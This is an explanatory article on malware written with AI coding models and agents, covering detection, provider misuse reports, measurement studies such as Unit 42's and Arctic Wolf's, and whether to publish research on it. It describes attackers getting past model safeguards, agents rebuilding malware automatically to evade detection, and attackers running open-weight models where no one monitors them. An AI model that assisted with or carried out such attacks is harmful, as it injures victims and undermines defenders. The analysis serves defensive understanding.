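# Malware built with AI coding models: how serious the threat is, and whether research on it should be published

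## What is AI-built malware, and why is research on it dual-use?

AI-built malware is harmful software made with the help of an AI model, usually a language model that can write and correct programs. University groups have built samples to see whether they could, AI companies have caught customers trying to make it, and security firms collect the samples they find. Nearly all of this work is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for both protection and harm, because a study that helps defenders prepare also helps attackers decide what is worth attempting. This raises two questions, which people in the field often argue about at the same time: how large the danger is to those who defend computers, and how much of their findings researchers, companies and governments should publish.

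### Malware and its main kinds

Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) define malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise harm the secrecy, integrity or availability of what is on the victim's machine. Their *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* is the malware handbook from NIST, the US standards agency.

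A virus copies itself into other programs or files and often spreads when a user opens them. A worm needs no host program and usually spreads without anyone's help. A Trojan horse looks harmless but has a hidden, harmful purpose. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key; many gangs now steal the files first and threaten to publish them as well. Spyware gathers information in secret, and an infostealer is spyware that takes passwords and other information a thief can sell. A backdoor lets an attacker send commands to the machine from elsewhere. A keystroke logger records what the user types. A rootkit changes the system to hide its own presence. Souppaya and Scarfone classify backdoors, keystroke loggers and rootkits as attacker tools rather than malware in the strict sense, because they cannot infect anything by themselves. They also advise against spending much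 time on the labels, because most malware combines several kinds.

A program is malware because of its purpose. Backup programs encrypt files, as ransomware does, and company help desks routinely control employees' computers remotely. Much of the code in malware is ordinary, so it is hard to get an AI model to refuse to write it.

### Coding models, coding agents and safeguards

A coding model is a language model that can write and correct software. The user describes a program in words and the model returns the code. In the simplest setup, the user runs the code and gives any error message back to the model. A coding agent is a coding model that runs in a loop with tools such as a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads any error and tries again, so the user does not need to be able to fix broken code.

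Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop misuse of a model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, monitors use, and closes the accounts of people who break the rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google disabled the accounts of attackers it caught using its Gemini models, and used the cases to improve its filters and the model. Some of the requests would have been harmless from someone else, the group added, and a developer can see the request but has to guess who is sending it.

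Most of these measures work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer then cannot monitor its use or close a user's account. Russian military hackers built a data-stealing program, PromptSteal, around an open model, and Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team called that choice a concern in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). The hackers reached the model through a hosting company, however, which could still cut them off. Open-weight models used to be too weak to break into systems unaided, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites recent research in which small, locally run models come close to the large commercial ones.

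Concern about AI-built malware has grown as the models have improved. In 2023 people put their requests to chatbots, and Happe and colleagues rate the commonly used models of that year as limited at security work. The early studies reviewed in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) mostly obtained single pieces of malicious code or parts of an attack, which a person then had to turn into something usable. During 2024 it became easy to connect models to other software. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, improved the results further, and by the end of 2025 prototypes built on them could match junior penetration testers, the people companies hire to break into their own systems. By spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had seen one Anthropic model complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's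 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had moved from asking a model for advice to letting it choose and run tools. Happe and colleagues date the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model to July 2026.

### Three things called "AI malware"

"AI-built malware" most often means malware that somebody wrote with a model's help. The model is used before the attack and the finished program contains no AI, so investigators have to infer the model's role from traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group, for example, found a model's explanatory comments in the source code of a program used against Ukrainian organisations, and concluded that a model had written part of it. When no traces survive, investigators can't be sure whether a model was used, so any count of such malware is rough.

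Other malware calls a model while it runs. The program on the victim's computer sends plain-language instructions to a model and carries out what comes back. *LABScon25 Replay*, a recorded conference talk from the security firm SentinelOne, calls this LLM-enabled malware (LLM stands for large language model). According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, the firm distinguishes it from malware that a model only helped to create, which the firm considered still immature in 2025. One example of LLM-enabled malware is PromptSteal, which was used against Ukraine in June 2025. That was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group saw malware query a language model in a live operation. In November 2025, the group listed five pieces of malware with new AI features, marking three as observed in operations and two as experimental.

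That marking matters because a sample can exist for years without a victim. MalTerminal, possibly the earliest program of this type, used OpenAI's GPT-4. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had ever deployed it, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences. Relying on an outside model is also a weakness. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, the program has to carry an access key, and if the provider revokes the key, the malware loses the functions that rely on the model.

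Other malware contains no AI but is disguised as an AI product. A criminal labels an ordinary password stealer or cryptocurrency miner as a popular chatbot and waits for people to download it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) draws on a collection that includes such files alongside programs that do use a model. The disguised files harm whoever installs them, but they are not evidence of what coding models can do.

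Loose use of the term "AI-built malware" produces strange statistics. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Ahi and Valizadeh, 2026) repeats an estimate that half of all malware detections in 2025 involved language models, up from 2% in 2021. The 2021 figure predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The survey also calls the same malware "LLM-generated" in one place and "LLM-assisted" in another, which are very different claims. Without a test that separates assisted malware from the rest, such figures are not evidence of how common it is.

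### How security software recognises malware

Signature detection recognises malware by matching it to known samples. Analysts at an antivirus company study a sample, pick out a characteristic pattern and send it to their customers' computers, where the software blocks any file that contains it. This works very well against known malware but poorly against anything new. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote in 2013 that signatures could not keep up once attackers could send each victim a slightly different program.

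Behavioural detection identifies malware by monitoring what programs do when they run, including which files they open and change, which settings they alter and which other machines they contact. If two ransomware programs share no code, a signature made for the first will miss the second. But both have to encrypt the victim's files, so software that monitors for an unfamiliar program rewriting documents may catch either. No single technique catches all malware, and Souppaya and Scarfone recommend running several together so that at least one may detect it.

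Modern offices usually use endpoint detection and response (EDR) for this, which is security software that watches individual computers and can stop programs on them. EDR also sends records, called telemetry, to the firm that sells it. Much of what anyone knows about malware in real use comes from this telemetry. Firms also share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address, that help others recognise the same attack.

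A coding model makes it easy to produce new versions of a program, which weakens signature-based detection more than other defences. The security firm Arctic Wolf reports that 39% of the samples in its study of AI-assisted malware had no detections from signature-based antivirus. That figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because signatures also tend to miss new malware that people write by hand. Judging it would require the same figure for handwritten malware, and evidence on whether behavioural detection would have stopped the AI-assisted samples. Unit 42, which belongs to a company that sells behavioural detection, says that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

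Malware that calls a model is harder to detect with signatures, because some of its code does not exist until the program runs. But the file contains the access key and the plain-language instructions from the start, and defenders can search for those. Researchers at SentinelOne found MalTerminal this way.

### What tests of a model measure

Souppaya and Scarfone describe malware kits, some sold and some free, that already let novices make capable, customised malware in 2013, before AI coding models were available. Showing that a novice can make malware with a coding model therefore proves little. A better measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other means available. Suppose novices finish some task 50% of the time with a model, and 40% of the time with a search engine and a bought kit. The model's uplift is then ten percentage points.

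AI companies' safety rules cover AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compares the thresholds at which its members think a model needs more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Two thresholds recur. One is reached when a model significantly helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and the other when a model can carry out a whole attack without a person. Anthropic's threshold explicitly mentions complex malware. The Forum says that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so each developer uses its own judgement. It also leaves open whether it is worse for a model to help one attacker a lot or many beginners a little.

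Developers and outside testers run misuse-relevant evaluations, which test whether a model is able to help with serious harm and whether it is willing to. A model may be able to write working malware but refuse, or it may agree but produce code that doesn't work.

Academic researchers more often build a proof of concept, a program written to show that something can be done, not to attack anyone. Some build a generation pipeline, which is the combination of model, instructions, tools and tests that a study uses to produce malware samples. The difference matters for publication because defenders can learn to block a single sample, but anyone with a working pipeline can keep making new ones.

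### One prototype, two audiences

On 27 August 2025, the security firm ESET (2025) announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET thought the program was a proof of concept but still called the threat "very real". Two days later it learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from beginning to end, and they found that open-weight models could do so in isolated test environments. During final testing, the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and that security firms search for new malware. ESET found it there without knowing who had made it, as Raz explained in CyberScoop's *NYU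 team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

The study gives defenders an early warning and advice on what to monitor. It also shows criminals that the idea works and that models anyone can download are good enough for it. Its estimate of what an attack would cost can help a hospital plan its security spending or a gang plan its business. Careful wording does not remove this risk, because the same information is useful to both.

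The researchers could still choose how much detail to release. Raz and colleagues state that they released no usable ransomware samples, and CyberScoop reports that they withheld many of the working materials for fear that attackers would use them. By then they no longer controlled the file on VirusTotal, although it does not function outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. People in computer security have disagreed since the 1990s about how openly to publish means of attack, and other researchers might have released more or less. Raz did not regret the early publicity, because it started people talking about defences. He also thinks that real attackers are probably already building something similar. If he is right, withholding the details will at most give defenders some extra time.

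## What have AI companies seen attackers build with their models?

Companies that run models on their own computers can see what users ask for, so they sometimes find malware while its author is still writing it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published such cases. At first, attackers mostly had models write tools for them. Since the second half of 2025, more attackers have let agents carry out parts of the break-in. The published cases are good evidence that attackers use models in these ways, but weak evidence of how often, because each company knows only about the attackers it catches.

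### A ransomware seller with basic coding skills

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used its Claude model to develop, market and distribute several versions of ransomware. The seller had only basic coding skills. He or she had been advertising the ransomware since January and sold it to other criminals on internet forums, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller appeared to depend on Claude and could not have written or repaired essential parts, such as the encryption, without it. The company banned the account and added ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malware.

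This is a good early example of a model making up for missing skill, but it is harder to say how much the model helped. Anthropic compared what the seller could do with and without Claude, but not with what they could have done using a bought malware kit. Claude's main effect may have been to turn a likely buyer of such kits into a supplier. We also can't tell from the asking price how many people bought the ransomware, or whether it worked for them.

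Another criminal described in the same announcement did more obvious damage without using ransomware to encrypt files. This person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show what most attackers want from a model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to find out by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers excluded accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify.

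They summarised what each account had done and matched the attack methods in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its tactics are attackers' aims at different points in an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and its techniques are ways of achieving those aims. Security firms use the same catalogue for ordinary attacks, which makes comparison easier. The matching produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques.

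Malware development was the most common use, appearing in 560 of the accounts (67.3%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. So most of these attackers wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer wanted help once they were inside.

The 67.3% is a share of accounts that Anthropic had already caught misusing Claude for cyberattacks, so it doesn't describe Claude's users or attackers in general. The category also includes custom scripts and tools for managing many online accounts automatically, which few people would call malware. An account counts even if nobody ever used the finished program against a victim.

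### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

Adding is unusual. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential will fail. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, and multiplying can hide an account that scores zero on one factor and high on the others.

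Suppose someone with clear criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, and Anthropic finds no victim. To use invented numbers, the case might score 0.8 for threat, 0.7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying the scores gives 0, the same as for a harmless user, but adding them gives 1.5 out of 3. The researchers also imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous program while experimenting with a coding agent. That user means no harm, but a developer would still want to know that its model could do this.

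Because the score is a sum, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An attack with no chance of working can still get a fairly high total, and two accounts with the same total may pose very different dangers. "Medium risk" in this study means that Anthropic considers the misuse moderately worrying, not that the user had a moderate chance of harming anyone.

### Did attackers become more dangerous?

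The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers, including some with little skill, were asking for more help with live operations. Observed cases of attackers looking up the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and observed cases of automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Capability development, which includes malware development, fell by 12%, though writing malware was still the most widespread use over the whole year.

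The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and its effect could be large. Suppose 100 risky accounts and 200 less risky ones misuse the model in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches a quarter of each group, so it bans 25 risky accounts and 50 others, and 33% of the banned accounts are risky. In the second half, it catches 64% of the risky accounts and still a quarter of the others. The risky share of banned accounts rises to 56% (64 of 114), although the mix of attackers has not changed.

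Some of the rise is probably real, because detection would have to improve a great deal to explain all of it. But the researchers' main reason for thinking so is that more of the banned users asked for help operating inside networks. That evidence comes from the same accounts, and such requests would also become more common in the data if Anthropic got better at noticing them. The 12% fall could likewise mean that attackers wrote less malware with Claude, or that Anthropic caught more people who were doing something else.

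The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because Anthropic rates techniques as well as accounts and gives a high weight to work inside a victim's network.

Technical skill poorly predicted the rest of an attacker's score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques an attacker used was a similarly weak predictor. The highest-scoring attacker, with a score of 100, was a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic had made public in November 2025, in a report that outside researchers criticised for lacking indicators of compromise. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk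 accounts. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had an agent link the steps of the attack together and carry them out, which ATT&CK has no category for.

### An espionage group that rebuilt its malware automatically

Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), contains the most worrying malware case so far. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of the attackers was an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The company's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

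The group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group used AI at every stage. When a security product detected one of its malware tools, AI agents automatically changed the tool and prepared it for use again.

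Detection used to slow attackers down, because once defenders recognised a custom tool, the group behind it needed skilled people to build a new one. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, since a capable attacker can now replace a tool faster than they can develop and deploy a new detection. The company qualifies this with "at least in theory", and its warning concerns defenders who rely only on static detections, such as signatures. It gives no figure for how often the rebuilt tools escaped detection.

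A July 2026 Microsoft report on how the group stole data and delivered malware supports part of Anthropic's account of this campaign. The evidence for the AI agents' role, however, comes from Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need skilled people?

Anthropic concludes from its September cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require highly skilled attackers. Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets, and got into at least 14. Anthropic says that campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

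Other cases fit less well with the claim that beginners can now do this work. Russian state espionage groups had skilled staff before they had Claude. Another group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and developed custom malware. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. In these cases the model probably increased how much capable people could do more than it replaced their skill.

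None of the attacks depended on an entirely new kind of technique. Anthropic thinks the main change was in the cost of labour. Agents worked on many victims at once, and some break-ins took only two or three hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

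Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a state group can automate the rebuilding of malware, but cases chosen this way cannot show how many groups do it. Any differences between these cases and the more ordinary accounts in the 832-account study would mostly reflect how the two sets were chosen.

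### No cyber misuse found on the strongest models

All the attackers in the September cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

The safeguards may well have worked, but there are other possible explanations. Guru and colleagues mention that Anthropic was studying its most capable model's offensive abilities before offering it to the wider public, so attackers had less opportunity to use it. Somebody may also have misused one of these models without being caught. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, because one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed each time.

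The finding means that current AI could do more for an attacker than the known cases show, because the attackers in those cases used models at least a step below the best.

### What Google and OpenAI report

Google has a wider view than the other two companies because it sees misuse of its Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at victims' organisations. A May 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on both sources and on Google's own research. It found that attackers, like other users, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting. The report said that attackers' use of AI to disguise malware was "often experimental".

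That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that two thirds of the accounts it studied developed malware. Much of the difference probably comes from who was counted. Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, and 80% of them had used Claude Code, a tool made for programming. Someone who asks a chatbot about a company's structure before attacking it may never do anything that leads to a ban. An account in Anthropic's study could also count towards many techniques, with a median of 16, so most accounts could have developed malware even if most of their requests were about other things.

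By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting much more automation, with attackers moving beyond basic prompting to systems of several agents, some using frameworks that anyone can download. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found on an exposed server. It could turn a newly published software fix into a working attack and launch it without a person involved, which Google said it had not seen before. The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a laboratory test.

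Google and Anthropic agree that the new problem is the speed and scale of attacks. Google writes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's researchers describe an earlier campaign in which a criminal used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

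Google and Anthropic differ more about stealth. According to Markovic, Google found that the agent frameworks were fast but left traces that made them easier to catch, whereas Anthropic describes a group, GTG-20006, using agents specifically to stay undetected. Both can be right, because Google was mostly describing ready-made tools that many attackers had picked up, and GTG-20006 was an experienced espionage group that had customised its own. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier. It also reports that defenders now have to deal with many AI-written exploits that do not work, despite their authors' claims.

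Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, goes further than these findings. He told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may be a sensible assumption for planning defences, but it is not a measurement. "In some capacity" also covers uses other than building malware, such as translating emails.

OpenAI's clearest malware cases are older. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used ChatGPT to develop and refine Windows malware. Unlike Anthropic's ransomware seller, the attacker already understood how Windows works internally. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported bans on accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups and had tried to develop password stealers and programs for controlling computers remotely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also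 describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing and malware.

OpenAI has since published more about scams and propaganda, including a Russian influence campaign in August 2026, so its reports contain little about whether malware writers have moved on to agents in the way that Anthropic and Google describe. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in an operation.

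### What providers miss

All of these reports can miss part of an attacker's work. An attacker can plan with one company's model, write code with another's and fix the code with a third, so each company sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. The server that Google found was connected to several commercial models and to models that ran locally, so no single AI company could have seen all of its activity. Banning an attacker may also only send them to a competitor.

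Accounts are also an imperfect way to count attackers. Guru and colleagues count each of their 832 accounts as one actor, but one person can open several accounts and a group can share one. Some attackers don't open an account at all. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activist's requests were mixed with the customers' own.

Outsiders can't easily check the companies' judgements. Anthropic decided which accounts to ban, which of those to study and how to score them, and it holds the conversations. It has good reasons not to publish them, since they contain malware and may identify victims. But it also has an interest in how the results look, because high scores make the threat seem urgent and a long list of bans makes its safeguards seem effective. Anthropic gave Verizon, the American telecoms company, an analysis of 11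 months of the data for its annual report on data breaches. That brought the results to more readers, but having a second team score a sample of the same accounts would be a better test of Anthropic's judgements.

The largest gap in what AI companies see is the use of open-weight models, which attackers can run themselves, where the developer can't monitor them. Attackers with the most to hide have the best reason to do this. Google has already seen it happen, according to ITPro. A group linked to China attacked American medical facilities and ran a local model inside cloud systems it had broken into. Google could report this because it also investigates attacks, but the group's use of the model would not appear in any AI company's count of banned accounts.

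## How much AI-written malware reaches real victims?

Attacks documented in 2026 show that AI-written code reaches real victims, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. AI companies seldom learn whether malware made with their models ever ran on a victim's computer, and security firms that find malware on their customers' computers usually can't tell how its author wrote it. In the most detailed count so far, about 3% of a collection of AI-related malware had turned up on one firm's customers' computers, and the firm's software had detected all of it. The data behind that count are old, and the figure is probably too low.

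### Unit 42's 405 samples

In August 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of 405 malware samples. The samples came from the company's own analyses of suspicious files, from VirusTotal and from research published by others. The study included any sample in which AI was a working part of the malware, helped to deliver it or appeared only in its branding, such as a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename.

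They then looked for each file in the telemetry from customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025, leaving out accounts used for testing. Twelve of the 405 appeared (3.0%). A second search, of files that customers' firewalls and security software had forwarded for analysis between June 2024 and June 2025, found 15 to 20 of the samples (about 4%). The security software raised an alert for each of the 12 files on customers' computers, and Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

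Most of the files that never appeared were proof-of-concept programs. Many would attack only the computer they ran on or a private network, and some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money. Often the only upload came from a university or a security research group. Other files came from companies that were testing their own defences and tended to upload the same file several times in a short period, during office hours. The rest were ordinary malware disguised as AI products.

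Most of the AI-related malware on VirusTotal is experimental, and some of it consists of academic prototypes like the one ESET mistook for criminal ransomware. Estimates that rely on public collections therefore overstate how much AI-written malware reaches real victims.

### The 12 files that reached customers

Most of the 12 belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family that several research groups believe was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 mentions seven variants in its text but lists eight in its samples, and the total reaches 12 only with eight. The developer compiled the variants between 1 and 6 January 2025. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI help, but it is weak evidence, because a programmer can change a few lines by hand and compile a new version within minutes.

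The other four files have much less to do with AI-written code:

- A fake recipe app, which Unit 42 describes as a "trojanized AI application", installed a backdoor. Unit 42 does not say that a model wrote it.
- A fake Dropbox installer delivered another backdoor. Unit 42 says that attackers use AI to write programs of this sort, but gives no evidence about this one.
- An infostealer arrived at the end of a chain of infection that earlier reporting had described as AI-enabled.
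- A malicious component posed as part of a Chinese antivirus product. Unit 42 included it because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-branded bait.

So the evidence that AI-written malware reached these customers comes almost entirely from one ransomware family.

The recipe app, the most widespread of the 12, appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but it counts as one file, just as a FunkSec variant does. The danger to defenders depends on how widely attackers distribute each program, which a percentage of files doesn't measure.

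### What the 3% leaves out

The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, 14 months before Unit 42 published the study. Most of the attacks in which agents did much of the work came after that June. Unit 42 does not say how many of its 405 samples also date from after June 2025, but any that do would be counted in the 97% not found in the records. If there were 200 such samples, the 12 files that were found would be about 6% of the remaining 205.

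Even so, Unit 42 concludes that malware authors "have not to date succeeded" in using AI to get past defences. Its data can support that conclusion for the first half of 2025, but they don't cover later cases such as GTG-20006, the espionage group that rebuilt its malware automatically.

The records also cover only one company's customers, who have paid for modern security software. Small businesses and home users with weaker protection would not appear in the records, and may be more likely to become victims.

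The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary malware. Public collections contain huge numbers of malicious files, and any one firm's customers encounter only some of them. If Unit 42 had run the same search for 405 handwritten samples, finding 12 would have meant that AI made no visible difference, while finding 100 would have made AI-related malware look unusually unsuccessful. Kovacs (2026) reported the study in the trade publication SecurityWeek under the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, but the claim about success rate can't be supported without this comparison.

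The perfect detection record is better evidence, since Unit 42 checked separately whether a file was present and whether it raised an alert. But it covers only 12 files, and security software that missed one such file in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. Eight of the files were versions of the same program, so the test was closer to five independent trials, and the same software would pass all five about a third of the time. The sample is also skewed, because malware that nobody had recognised could not have been among the 405.

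### Arctic Wolf's 22,000 files

Researchers at Arctic Wolf wrote rules to search malware repositories for signs of AI, such as tutorial-style comments, emoji, leftovers from a chatbot's web search and connections to a language model. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files matched, about 55 times as many as Unit 42 studied.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Arctic Wolf's number roughly measures how much malware with visible traces of AI had been made and collected. Unit 42's number measures how many known files turned up on a particular set of protected computers. A file in a repository may be a student's failed experiment or a copy of malware that hit a thousand companies, and each counts as one file.

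The rules were also rather crude. Emoji in simple Windows scripts accounted for 30% of the matches, but people also put emoji in scripts they write themselves. Arctic Wolf's analysts examined only 92 files by hand and chose them partly for variety, so they cannot say how often the rules were wrong. Wrong matches may also explain why no signature-based antivirus detected 39% of the files. Some of these were probably new malware, but others may have been harmless scripts.

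The files examined by hand varied widely in quality. More than half had names beginning with "deepseek", which suggests that their creators copied code from the Chinese company's model without renaming the files. Some of the non-functional programs failed at once because they tried to load a component that doesn't exist. One program labeled as a rootkit could spread and mine cryptocurrency, but bugs prevented it from hiding itself. By contrast, the developers of one infostealer had taken it through six generations and sold it to other criminals. Across the whole collection, Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known state or criminal groups.

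Arctic Wolf thinks AI has made malware easier to create, and points to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The monthly count of files matching the rules rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March. It then stayed between roughly 1,300 and 2,500 for the rest of the period, with no clear upward trend, even though coding models improved a great deal. The number of people making malware this way may have levelled off, or newer models and more careful malware makers may have left fewer traces, so the rules missed a growing share of AI-written malware.

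### Why a finished program seldom reveals its author

Most signs of AI authorship are in the source code, where analysts look at comments and layout. A compiler discards the comments and much of the layout, but scripts usually keep them because the computer runs the text more or less as written. Rules that search for comments and emoji therefore find many more scripts than compiled programs. Even in a script, these signs show only that part of the text resembles a model's output. In one case discussed in *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, analysts at the security firm Huntress asked an AI model whether AI had written a script, which is not a reliable test.

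The best example of the problem is VoidLink, a framework for secretly controlling Linux servers, including cloud servers. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that its analysts first took the framework for the work of an advanced group because it was so mature and well engineered. Planning documents seemed to confirm this, since they divided more than 30 weeks of work among three teams. But the analysts had watched the framework grow much faster than planned.

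The explanation came from files the developer had accidentally left exposed on a server. They showed that an AI model had written the plan, including the teams in it, and that a coding agent had then written most of the program. Development probably began in late November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point Research concluded that a single person had probably directed all of it. Without the developer's mistake, analysts would presumably still attribute VoidLink to a team.

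VoidLink also has real victims, although the link between them and AI-written code is less certain. Talos, the threat research group at the technology company Cisco, knows of several victims from September 2025 to January 2026, mostly technology companies. Some of these attacks came before the November start date. Talos suggests that the attackers were using version 1.0, while the leaked documents describe the development of version 2.0. If so, the best evidence of AI authorship concerns a version that wasn't used against the early victims. Talos also can't rule out that the attacks were red-team exercises, in which a company pays people to attack it. The attackers did not appear to use AI in the break-ins.

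Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* advises analysts to assume by default that AI may have helped write any malware they find. This is sensible in an investigation because it stops analysts from inferring a large team from a large program. But the assumption would be useless for counting AI-written malware, since every sample would qualify.

Some mistakes about authorship raise the counts of AI-written malware, and others lower them. Broad criteria include ordinary malware with AI branding, and crude detection rules match some code that people wrote. But analysts miss AI-written programs that show no trace of AI use, and skilled attackers are the most likely to remove those traces. The known samples therefore make AI-written malware look clumsier and easier to detect than it is.

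The measured share that reaches victims is probably also too low, because researchers announce that they used AI and criminals usually do not. In a hypothetical example, researchers write 400 programs with AI and never attack anyone, while criminals write 600, of which 60 reach a victim. The true share is 6%. If analysts recognise all 400 of the researchers' programs but only 30 of the criminals', including three that reached a victim, they measure a share of 3 in 430, or 0.7%. Most of the programs they recognise are harmless experiments, even though most of the AI-written malware is criminal.

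### The 80% figure that MIT Sloan withdrew

One well-known estimate counted attacks by groups said to use AI, which avoided the problem of identifying AI-written code. In the April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to groups that they said used AI.

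The figure of 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight groups. Once the researchers had classified a group as a user of AI, they counted all of its recorded attacks, whether or not there was any sign of AI in them. Three large groups, LockBit, RansomHub and Akira, account for 1,677 of the attacks. FunkSec, for which the evidence of AI-written ransomware is much better, accounts for 74, or 2.6% of the 2,811.

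The evidence about the groups was also poor. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that the researchers cited US government advisories that never mention AI, and that they neither defined "AI-enabled" nor supplied a dataset. For Akira, they cited a web page with "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, which is a prediction, not evidence about the attacks they had counted.

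The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The researchers attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in their main text, but wrote in their summary that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. By September 2025, Sivesind (2025) was writing in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data".

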